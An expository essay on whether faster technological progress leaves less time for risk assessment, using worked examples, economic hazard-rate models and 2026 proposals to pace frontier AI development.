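# Does Faster Technological Progress Leave Less Time to Assess Risks? Nuclear Weapons, Aviation and AI

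## What the time for risk assessment is, and what could shorten it

Assessing the risks of a new technology means finding out what harm it can do, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it. Many people who write about technology policy believe that fast progress leaves less time for this work. Today the worry is most often about artificial intelligence (AI), where companies release stronger models every few months. Nuclear weapons and aviation have longer histories against which to check the claim. It holds only under certain conditions, and people who disagree about it are often measuring different stretches of time.

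The *assessment window* is the time between when someone could first recognise a danger and when the technology exposes people to it in a way that is hard to reverse. The *response time* is the time needed to study the danger and put an adequate safeguard in place. The *margin* is the assessment window minus the response time, and it is negative when people are exposed to the danger before the safeguard is ready.

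All of these definitions involve some judgement. The window opens when a danger becomes recognisable, which may be long before anybody acts on it, so a society can waste much of a long window. It closes once exposure is hard to reverse, and technologies differ a lot in how easily that exposure can be reversed. A company can switch off a service that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a weapon design that has spread. What counts as "adequate" depends on how much remaining danger people will accept.

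"Speed" also covers two rates. The *pace of capability* is how fast the best available version of a technology improves, and the *pace of deployment* is how fast people put the technology to real use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from capability to deployment into four stages: invention of new methods, innovation in the form of products, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion through society. Diffusion can require changes to firms, norms and laws, and it can be much slower than invention.

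*Decision time*, the minutes or hours that a commander or operator has to act in a crisis, is also distinct from the time available to assess risks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. They cite Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. But a short decision time does not imply a short time for assessment, since planners can spend years studying a missile that would give them only minutes of warning.

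The margin also does not show whether faster progress makes the world safer over decades. Faster progress may reduce state risk, which builds up with every year spent at a given level of technology, while it raises transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology.

### The argument and a worked example

The argument that speed leaves too little time for risk assessment needs three premises:

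1. Deployment follows capability closely, so faster improvement brings earlier exposure.
2. Response time does not shrink as capability speeds up.
3. Nobody can recognise the danger much earlier than before.

If deployment keeps up with capability and people recognize the risks no earlier, the window gets shorter. If the response also takes as long as before, the margin shrinks by the same amount.

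Suppose researchers can recognise a danger at month 0 in a product due for release at month 12. Studying the danger takes 6 months and building a safeguard takes another 4, which leaves a margin of 2 months. The table shows what happens when the developers work twice as fast, under different assumptions about everything else.

| Case | Window (months) | Response time (months) | Margin (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
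| Original pace | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 | +2 |
| Release comes twice as fast, nothing else changes | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| The study also takes half as long, the safeguard does not | 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | −1 |
| Study and safeguard both take half as long | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Researchers recognise the danger 4 months earlier | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Release must wait for the safeguard | 10 | 10 | 0 |

How much a speed-up matters depends heavily on how long the window was to begin with, relative to the response time. Let W be the window and R the response time. If the technology speeds up by a factor s and the response by a factor r, the new margin is W/s − R/r, which is positive only when W/R is greater than s/r. In the example, W/R is 1.2, so a speed-up of more than 20% makes the margin negative unless the response speeds up too. With a 12-month window and a one-month response, the technology could go almost twelve times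 faster and the margin would still be positive.

When study and safeguard both take half as long, the margin before release is still positive, but it falls from 2 months to 1. This is harmless if everything else also takes half as long. But if some delay takes as long as before, such as six weeks to hire a specialist, it would now push the safeguard past the release date, which it would not have done with a 2-month margin.

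A rule that release must wait for the safeguard keeps the margin from going negative, however fast capability advances. The drawback is that a finished product may sit unused, as it does for 4 months in the example. The rule works only if it binds everyone who could release the product and if release is what creates the danger.

### When exposure follows capability

Deployment often lags far behind capability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. Slides by Narayanan on the same theme include early figures showing that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are too old to be a good guide to current use, but they show that many people can adopt a technology without relying on it heavily. If a hospital takes three years to approve a tool, a model that is released six months sooner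 may not reach patients any sooner.

Some dangers, though, arise before a technology is in ordinary use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between the demonstration of a capability, its operational deployment and the transformation of society, and argues that each may have its own timeline. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, so people with access to the unreleased system have to evaluate it before deployment. For job losses, by contrast, the paper assumes that disruption unfolds over years, which gives governments time to react by tying labour policy to measured changes in employment and wages.

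So the premise about deployment may be false for one danger of a technology and true for another. Slow diffusion protects against harms that come from widespread reliance, but it protects much less against harms that a single user, thief or failed experiment could cause.

### Whether the response speeds up too

MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment mainly supports the premise about response time. They compress the technological history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. They note that if every process had sped up equally, the same events would just have happened sooner. But people would not think, talk or learn any faster, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. They therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did over the real century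 but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. It is hard to believe that their decisions would be as good.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that AI systems that carry out AI research may speed up work on safety less than work on capability, because safety is harder to measure. It also warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty measures, such as restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

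These arguments are about what is likely, and they do not show that response time is fixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that developers can revise some technical restrictions quickly, while testing, coordination and institutional change take longer. AI assistance could improve evaluation and defence as well as capability, and the paper does not assume which effect is larger. A response consists of several steps, and it seems fairly safe to say that the slow ones come to take up most of the time. In the table, halving the study time alone still leaves the margin at minus 1.

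Faster progress can even lengthen the response to a risk, because researchers may have to start again if the technology changes during their study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from regulation. Under some rules, the amount of computation used to train a model determines which safety requirements apply. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computation when the models run, which may make thresholds based on training computation less effective. The report also notes that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

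### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call this mismatch the *pacing problem* and argue that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Marchant (2011) gave an influential statement of the problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, arguing that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others get no meaningful oversight.

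Procedure causes part of the delay. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how US agencies have to produce layers of analysis for each new rule and prepare it for challenges in court, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. By the time a narrow rule takes effect, the practice it was meant to stop may have changed. Because of this, Dickinson draws the unusual conclusion that lawmakers should mostly avoid writing specific rules and rely instead on general law, such as negligence, fraud and product liability, which courts can apply to new practices as they appear.

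Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, had already questioned whether the law usually needs to catch up with new technology. Killing someone is murder whatever device the killer uses, and a new model of car is subject to the old rules of the road. Where a new technology does raise a doubt, courts can often settle it by analogy. In 1955 an English court decided, without new legislation, when a contract accepted by telex took effect. It had one rule for the telephone and another for the post, and it chose the telephone rule because telex was also instantaneous.

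She did not claim that this always works. A new technology can undermine the reason for an old rule, or fall outside a rule that ought to cover it. In a later article, Bennett Moses argued that drafting laws in technology-neutral language is not enough, and that the legal system as a whole has to keep treating different technologies fairly as they evolve. Dickinson himself gives the example of the 1976 US copyright statute, which Congress tried to write in neutral terms. Home video recorders and later digital streaming still led to disputes that its drafters had not foreseen.

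Another way to shorten the response is *soft law*, which covers guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and similar measures that no court enforces directly. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls colleagues who insisted some 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and observes that the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law is faster, and it is sometimes enforced indirectly, as when leading journals refuse stem cell papers from researchers who do not follow the agreed standards. But when Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that the programme delivered what it promised. A guideline that changes nobody's behaviour is not an adequate safeguard, so even if it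 appears within weeks, it does not shorten the response time in the sense used here.

General rules answer the worry about speed rather well for many harms. When a court awards damages to the first victims, every later seller has a reason to be careful, without anyone having to forecast the harm. But this method works only after harm has occurred. Dickinson proposes that innovation should go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm. In the terms used here, he accepts a negative margin and relies on correction afterwards. That policy is reasonable for a defective appliance, but much less attractive where the first serious accident would be very large or impossible to undo.

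The pacing problem is also narrower than the premise about response time because it concerns law, and many safeguards do not need new law. For example, an engineer can redesign a valve, or a company can delay a product.

### When changes come faster than responses

So far the example has involved one danger and one release. Technologies such as AI change repeatedly, and Sienicki and Sienicki give a formal version of the problem for that case. Let τ(capability) be the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and τ(response) the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The worrying condition is

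τ(capability) < τ(response).

According to the paper, the timing inequality does not imply that control must fall further and further behind. Let A(t) be the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, C(t) society's capacity to control them, and G(t) = A(t) − C(t) the gap. The gap widens when A grows faster than C. The timing inequality compares two durations and does not measure how much each change adds to A or how much each response adds to C.

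In a hypothetical case, a developer changes a system every 2 months, and each change adds one unit of capability. A safeguard update takes 6 months and covers everything the system could do when work on the update began. The safety team starts a new update as soon as it finishes the last. Changes come three times as often as safeguard updates, but the gap between capability and safeguards does not keep growing. Once the process is running, the gap goes from 3 units to 4 to 5 and back to 3, and this cycle repeats indefinitely.

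The gap depends on the size of each change as well as its timing. If every change adds two units instead of one, the gap moves between 6 and 10 on the same schedule. If the changes keep getting bigger, the gap widens even though both intervals stay the same.

Existing protection also matters, since engineers often build in spare capacity so that a structure can bear more than its expected load. A gap that stays at 5 units is acceptable if the original safeguards can tolerate 6, but unsafe if they can tolerate only 2. A widening gap may also stay within acceptable limits for some time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, and that developers can postpone deployment until a response is ready.

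As the paper acknowledges, there is no agreed scale for either capability or control. This is a serious limitation, because it means the model cannot show that control of AI is falling behind. The model is useful mainly for showing that "the danger is growing" does not follow from "changes come faster than responses".

### The Collingridge dilemma

Scholars have long discussed the premise that nobody can recognise the danger much earlier. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that controlling a technology poses a dilemma. While the technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma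 of control*, 2018). By then firms have invested, users have adjusted their lives, and both resist change.

If this were always true, there would be almost no time to assess the risks of any technology, fast or slow, so the dilemma is not mainly about speed. Whether speed makes it worse depends on how people learn of the harm. When harm shows up through use, faster deployment brings both the evidence and the dependence sooner. But if harm takes twenty years to appear in each person, as with some cancers, faster deployment gives no earlier warning and exposes many more people in the meantime.

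Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often milder than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, surveys environmental, health and safety risks over about four decades and finds that most of the successes involved familiar mechanisms of harm, even where the technology was new. A new kind of factory, for example, still burns fuel and releases substances whose effects chemists already understand. The hardest cases were those in which scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already widely used. For example, they linked car exhaust to photochemical smog in the 1950s and chlorofluorocarbons to ozone depletion in the 1970s. The article concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

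Two other groups of technologies were also hard to assess. In the first, the risk depends mostly on how people choose to use a versatile tool. The article puts AI in the second group, where a single name covers a loose collection of methods. For both groups, early study of the technology itself can reveal only part of the risk.

Knowledge is not the only factor, either. Scientists understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and had confirmed its potential importance two or three decades before it reached the policy agenda. Governments had time but did not use it. By contrast, biologists in the 1970s could not say how dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) might be, but they observed a moratorium while experts assessed the question. Strong control made up for weak knowledge, or perhaps, as the article concedes,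 the researchers were simply lucky.

The survey sorts its cases by informed judgement, not by a systematic count. It also treats late regulation as a success if it eventually catches up, as when exhaust controls were introduced after millions of polluting cars were already on the road. That is fair only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling show that he put much of his effort into remedies, which later writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect. He favoured making decisions in small steps, keeping several technical options open, and choosing technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also thought that competition between firms or countries could narrow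 the range of options people considered. These remedies all delay the point at which exposure becomes hard to reverse, so they can lengthen the assessment window without better foresight or slower progress.

The evidence on the three premises includes formal models, which show what follows if the premises hold. The histories of nuclear weapons and aviation give dates for recognition, exposure and safeguards, and comparisons across many technologies help to show whether those two are typical. Current practice in armed forces and AI companies shows how long testing takes and whether it is finished before release. Old forecasts show how much warning people have had.

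## Formal models of speed and risk

The margin describes one danger and one safeguard. Economists who model technological risk usually ask more broadly whether a society that develops increasingly powerful technologies is more or less likely to survive if it moves faster. Their models show which assumptions the answer depends on, but do not measure any real risk.

### Hazard rates, state risk and transition risk

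The models start from the *hazard rate*, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard rate of 1% a month gives a cumulative risk of 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11%.

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, so unlike a probability it can exceed 1. A cumulative risk of 2 leaves a 13.5% chance of survival, and an infinite cumulative risk leaves none. A society can therefore survive indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Even a hazard rate of one in a thousand per year makes catastrophe certain eventually if it never falls.

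The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk (or step risk) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Large nuclear arsenals are a plausible example of state risk, since every year brings another chance of a mistaken launch. The first run of a dangerous experiment is a transition risk because researchers face it once, whether they run the experiment next year or in thirty years.

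If a society moves through the same levels of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long at each one and incurs half the state risk. Transition risk stays the same, provided that each step is as dangerous as before. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this accounting to AI, where slower research means more months with each generation of models, and so more state risk, while transition risk depends only on how far capability advances. On this accounting alone, faster progress lowers total risk. The case for slowing down has to rest on something the accounting leaves out, such as safeguards that take time to build, or steps that become more dangerous when people rush them.

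### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop the argument for speed in detail. They study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and technology keeps advancing through every level. The derivation has three steps:

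1. Cumulative risk is the sum, over all future moments, of the hazard rate at each moment times the length of that moment.
2. Since technology passes through each level once, one can add up the same risk level by level. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate there, and v(A) the speed at which technology advances there. Crossing a small interval dA takes a time of dA/v(A).
3. Cumulative risk is therefore ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA. A higher speed at any level reduces the risk incurred at that level and does not affect the others.

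Suppose a society spends 50 years at each of three levels of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% a year, and is safe after that. The cumulative risk is 0.35 and the chance of survival is 70%. If it moves twice as fast, the cumulative risk falls to 0.175 and the chance of survival rises to 84%.

By year 50, people on the faster path would have finished their most dangerous period, while those on the slow path would only just be starting theirs. Cumulative risk on the faster path would by then be 0.15, three times that on the slow path, so people living through it might understandably conclude that speed had made their world more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue, in reverse, that returning the world to its 1924 condition might lower the hazard rate for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

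The argument depends on the hazard rate eventually falling, and the simple model gives no reason why it should. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it forward. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, the danger from AI grows with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, so faster growth raises the hazard rate. This does not contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, but people alive today also care about when it happens.

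The result also applies only when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together, including both vaccine development and the tools for engineering pathogens.

### When safety keeps to the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Let the hazard rate be the product of two terms. The first is the level of technology, (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a larger k means faster progress. The other is (1 + t)^(−2), which stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is then

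(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2) = (1 + t)^(k − 2).

They show that cumulative risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when k is above 1. The table shows the calculation for k = 0.5 and k = 1.5.

| | Slower technology (k = 0.5) | Faster technology (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | (1 + t)^(−1.5) | (1 + t)^(−0.5) |
| Cumulative risk by t = 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative risk by t = 99 | 1.8 | 18 |
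| Cumulative risk over all time | 2 | infinite |
| Chance of surviving indefinitely | 13.5% | 0 |

The hazard rate falls in both columns, so the faster society becomes safer every year, but not quickly enough, because technology adds danger faster than the passage of time reduces it.

This restates the premise about response time. If laws, institutions and expertise improve at their own pace, faster progress means that safeguards are weaker when technology reaches any given level. The example is deliberately extreme, since better instruments and more wealth surely improve safety to some extent. It shows that acceleration can be disastrous even in a world that is steadily getting safer, but it doesn't show that acceleration would be disastrous in ours.

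### What wealth and policy change

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a fuller model to explain why the hazard rate might fall. In this model, a planner can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. New technology always adds danger unless the planner responds, but it also makes people richer. An extra unit of consumption then matters less to them, and they have a more valuable future to lose. At first the planner accepts more risk for the sake of growth. Later, the planner favors safety over extra consumption, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

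In the model, long-run survival depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never want to give up enough consumption to keep the cumulative risk finite.

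With γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the hazard rate starts to fall after about 25 years and the chance of survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of these values were chosen to make the illustration clear, so the result is not a forecast. Still, it suggests that the benefit of a ten-year jump can be modest even under favourable assumptions.

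The planner in this model knows the danger and adjusts policy the moment technology changes, so the response time is zero. The model therefore cannot show whether safeguards would be in place before exposure, which seems a more serious limitation for this question than the choice of any parameter value.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is optimal, given how much the planner values the future. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal. Governments' decades of delay on climate change also suggest that actual policy falls short. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against reading their paper as a case against regulation, because faster growth helps in their model largely by leading to strict regulation sooner.

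### Transition risk and the pace of experiments

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. They make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to make the same progress, so the total transition risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1).

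If ζ is 1, changing the speed does not change the total risk. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger and the interval between pulls makes no difference. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. That could happen if one safety team had to supervise two experiments at once and missed things it would otherwise have caught. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the total risk by about 29%.

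Policy can change this too. Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk even for some values of ζ above 1, because a higher hazard rate prompts more caution. The paper acknowledges that its equation makes this look too easy, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover any number of experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself. If transition risk were the only risk, stopping technological progress altogether would be safest.

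In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high, because some risky technologies already exist and stagnation would leave people exposed to them. The blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the revision on the case where the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth raises transition risk but lowers state risk, and the safest rate can be finite.

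Suppose, for example, that ζ is 2 and that at today's pace a society faces a cumulative state risk of 0.20 and a cumulative transition risk of 0.05, for a total of 0.25. At twice the pace, state risk falls to 0.10 and transition risk rises to 0.10, for a total of 0.20. At four times the pace, they are 0.05 and 0.20, and the total is back at 0.25. Twice today's pace is safest here, but if the two starting figures were swapped, half of today's pace would be safest. Using this model to argue for speeding up or slowing down therefore requires some idea of how large each kind of risk is now.

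### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The planner in those models knows how dangerous each technology is, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who has to find out in *Technology Speed Limits*. *Learning by doing* means finding out about a technology's dangers by building and using more of it, as happened in aviation through accidents. *Learning by waiting* means finding out about them as time passes, without expanding the technology's use.

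Waiting deprives people of a technology that may turn out to be good, so it is worthwhile mainly when they cannot undo a mistake. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad. Over ten years at full scale, it yields benefits worth 10 a year if it is good and harm worth 8 a year if it is bad. People learn which it is after one year, either from a laboratory study that needs no deployment or only from use. If the evidence is favourable, deployment goes to full scale after that year. The table gives the expected value of three choices.

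| Situation | Deploy fully now | Wait a year | Deploy at a tenth of full scale for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study reveals the truth, deployment is reversible | **46** | 45 | 45.1 |
| Study reveals the truth, deployment is irreversible | 10 | **45** | 41.5 |
| Only use reveals the truth, deployment is irreversible | 10 | 9 | **41.5** |

If people can withdraw the technology, deploying it immediately risks at most one bad year, so they may as well start. If they cannot withdraw it, deploying it immediately risks ten bad years, and waiting is far better. If they can discover the danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and the best choice is a small trial.

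In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, both kinds of learning happen together, and one can depend on the other, as when a side effect appears only after a product has been in use for years. A firm decides how far to scale up the technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may bear less than its share of the harm if the technology turns out badly, or take more than its share of the gains if it turns out well.

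They find that the regulator's best tool is an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum scale for the technology that she sets at each date. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the limit and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. As evidence comes in, the regulator decides how far to raise the limit, always setting it at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself.

Their first theorem is that no other rule, including a tax, gives the regulator a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. She does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants, so she judges each rule by the worst result it could produce across all the possibilities the model allows. If the firm knows no more than she does, she can do no better than run the technology herself, and the limit keeps the firm from going faster than she would. If the firm knows more and goes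 slower than the limit, it does so because it has seen bad news or wants to keep its options open, and the authors prove that society does not lose from this.

The second theorem shows that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would stick to later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. With any other such rule, she could at some point do better by replacing it. This matters in practice because a firm that expects the rules to change may adjust its behaviour to influence the change.

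These theorems concern the form of a good rule, not how low the limit should be. If a regulator expects little danger, or thinks waiting would reveal little, the limit may hardly constrain the firm. The model also assumes that there is only one firm and no foreign rival, and that the regulator can see the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. Those assumptions may be realistic for a drug, but they are much less so for software that a company develops and uses internally.

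Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as researchers find fixes or governments build institutions. Waiting then has a second benefit, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. They assume that fixes come no faster, and perhaps more slowly, once the technology is at a large scale.

In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's earlier model, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), society learns about the risk only as time passes, however widely the technology is adopted. It is therefore better to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as good news accumulates. Contrary to the usual intuition about promising technologies, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage would be large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because there is more to lose from adopting it before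 the evidence is in. Where evidence comes mainly from use, their case for slow adoption is weaker, though the table suggests that small trials would still be better than full deployment.

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In 2026 the idea of a speed limit moved from economic theory into AI policy. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

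In August the group followed up with a narrower set of proposals for the United States. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has four options:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier
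- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

In the group's example, AI development at full speed takes 1.5 years to get from systems that fully automate software engineering to systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which the group thinks would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

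In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

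In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for legislation, including speed limits. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

The waiting period would add much less than a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international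 agreement. The AI Futures Project has changed its mind about its own options, and for now it prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over a cap based on risk assessments.

Lifland and Amodei disagree less about whether to slow down than about what a year of safety research achieves.

### What a year of safety research could buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model around that question. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the hazard rate at any time is

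(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

Each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the hazard from every later model. A regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake during a longer delay.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example, including the 18 months of development and the 75% risk. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fits to the example. The whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures), and the company has 18 +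 12 = 30 months.

That looks comfortable, but the minimum time is inversely proportional to the productivity of safety research:

| Productivity relative to Gan's fitted value | Minimum months of safety research | Months available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | 30 |
| 0.69 | 24.9 | 30 |
| 0.57 | about 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 34.4 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 68.8 | 30 |

If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises. A higher value does not guarantee success, because a company that devotes everything to safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore considers a plan in which the company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then develops its models on the original schedule, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, the same development work takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps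 both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy can keep both.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the fitted productivity, the risk under the plan is 2%. But customers would get no service for the first 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

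The 8% and the 75% both follow from the scenario's inputs, and nobody has measured either. The AI Futures Project offered its 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" and said that it was highly uncertain. Gan then assumed that a 12-month pause at the start caused the fall from 75% to 40%, and calculated from this that safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard every month. So the fitted productivity, on which all the other results depend, is a guess about risk converted into a monthly rate. Gan says these are judgements rather than estimates, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower median risks of 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower risk would not change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan scales the ceiling down along with the risk.

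If safety research achieves nothing, using minimum computing shares to slow development from 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points. The risk rises because the company spends longer with dangerous models, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest case. A pause near the start can still help, because the company returns with more computing power and gets through the dangerous later stages faster. But this depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, catching up after the pause could increase the risk.

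In Gan's model, the monthly value of a short pause is the knowledge gained times the risk still ahead, minus the hazard incurred during the pause. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, so each month of pause reduces cumulative risk by about 0.117. Late in the scenario the current model is already dangerous and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce, so from month 15.9 a pause adds more risk than it removes.

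The AI Futures Project would rather gain the time late, when more capable AI systems could help with the safety work. Gan tests this idea with a 12-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, the best time to pause is still the start. The best time moves to month 9.2 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models, and even then the later pause leaves a 27% risk instead of 30%. In this scenario, pausing at the wrong time adds much less risk than not pausing at all, provided that safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes.

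### Technology or the calendar

The models differ mainly in whether they assume that safety improves with technology or with time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models, it improves with technology and the wealth it brings, so faster progress also brings protection sooner. In an early AI model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), safety instead improves with time, and each year of safety research reduces an initial risk of 50% by about one percentage point.

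Other models allow safety research to depend on both technology and calendar time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lets the productivity of safety research depend on how capable AI models are. When that productivity is constant and safety gets a fixed share of computing power, safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month, however fast capability advances. Amodei's position also combines the two, since he says that safety research had to wait for better models and now needs another year or two.

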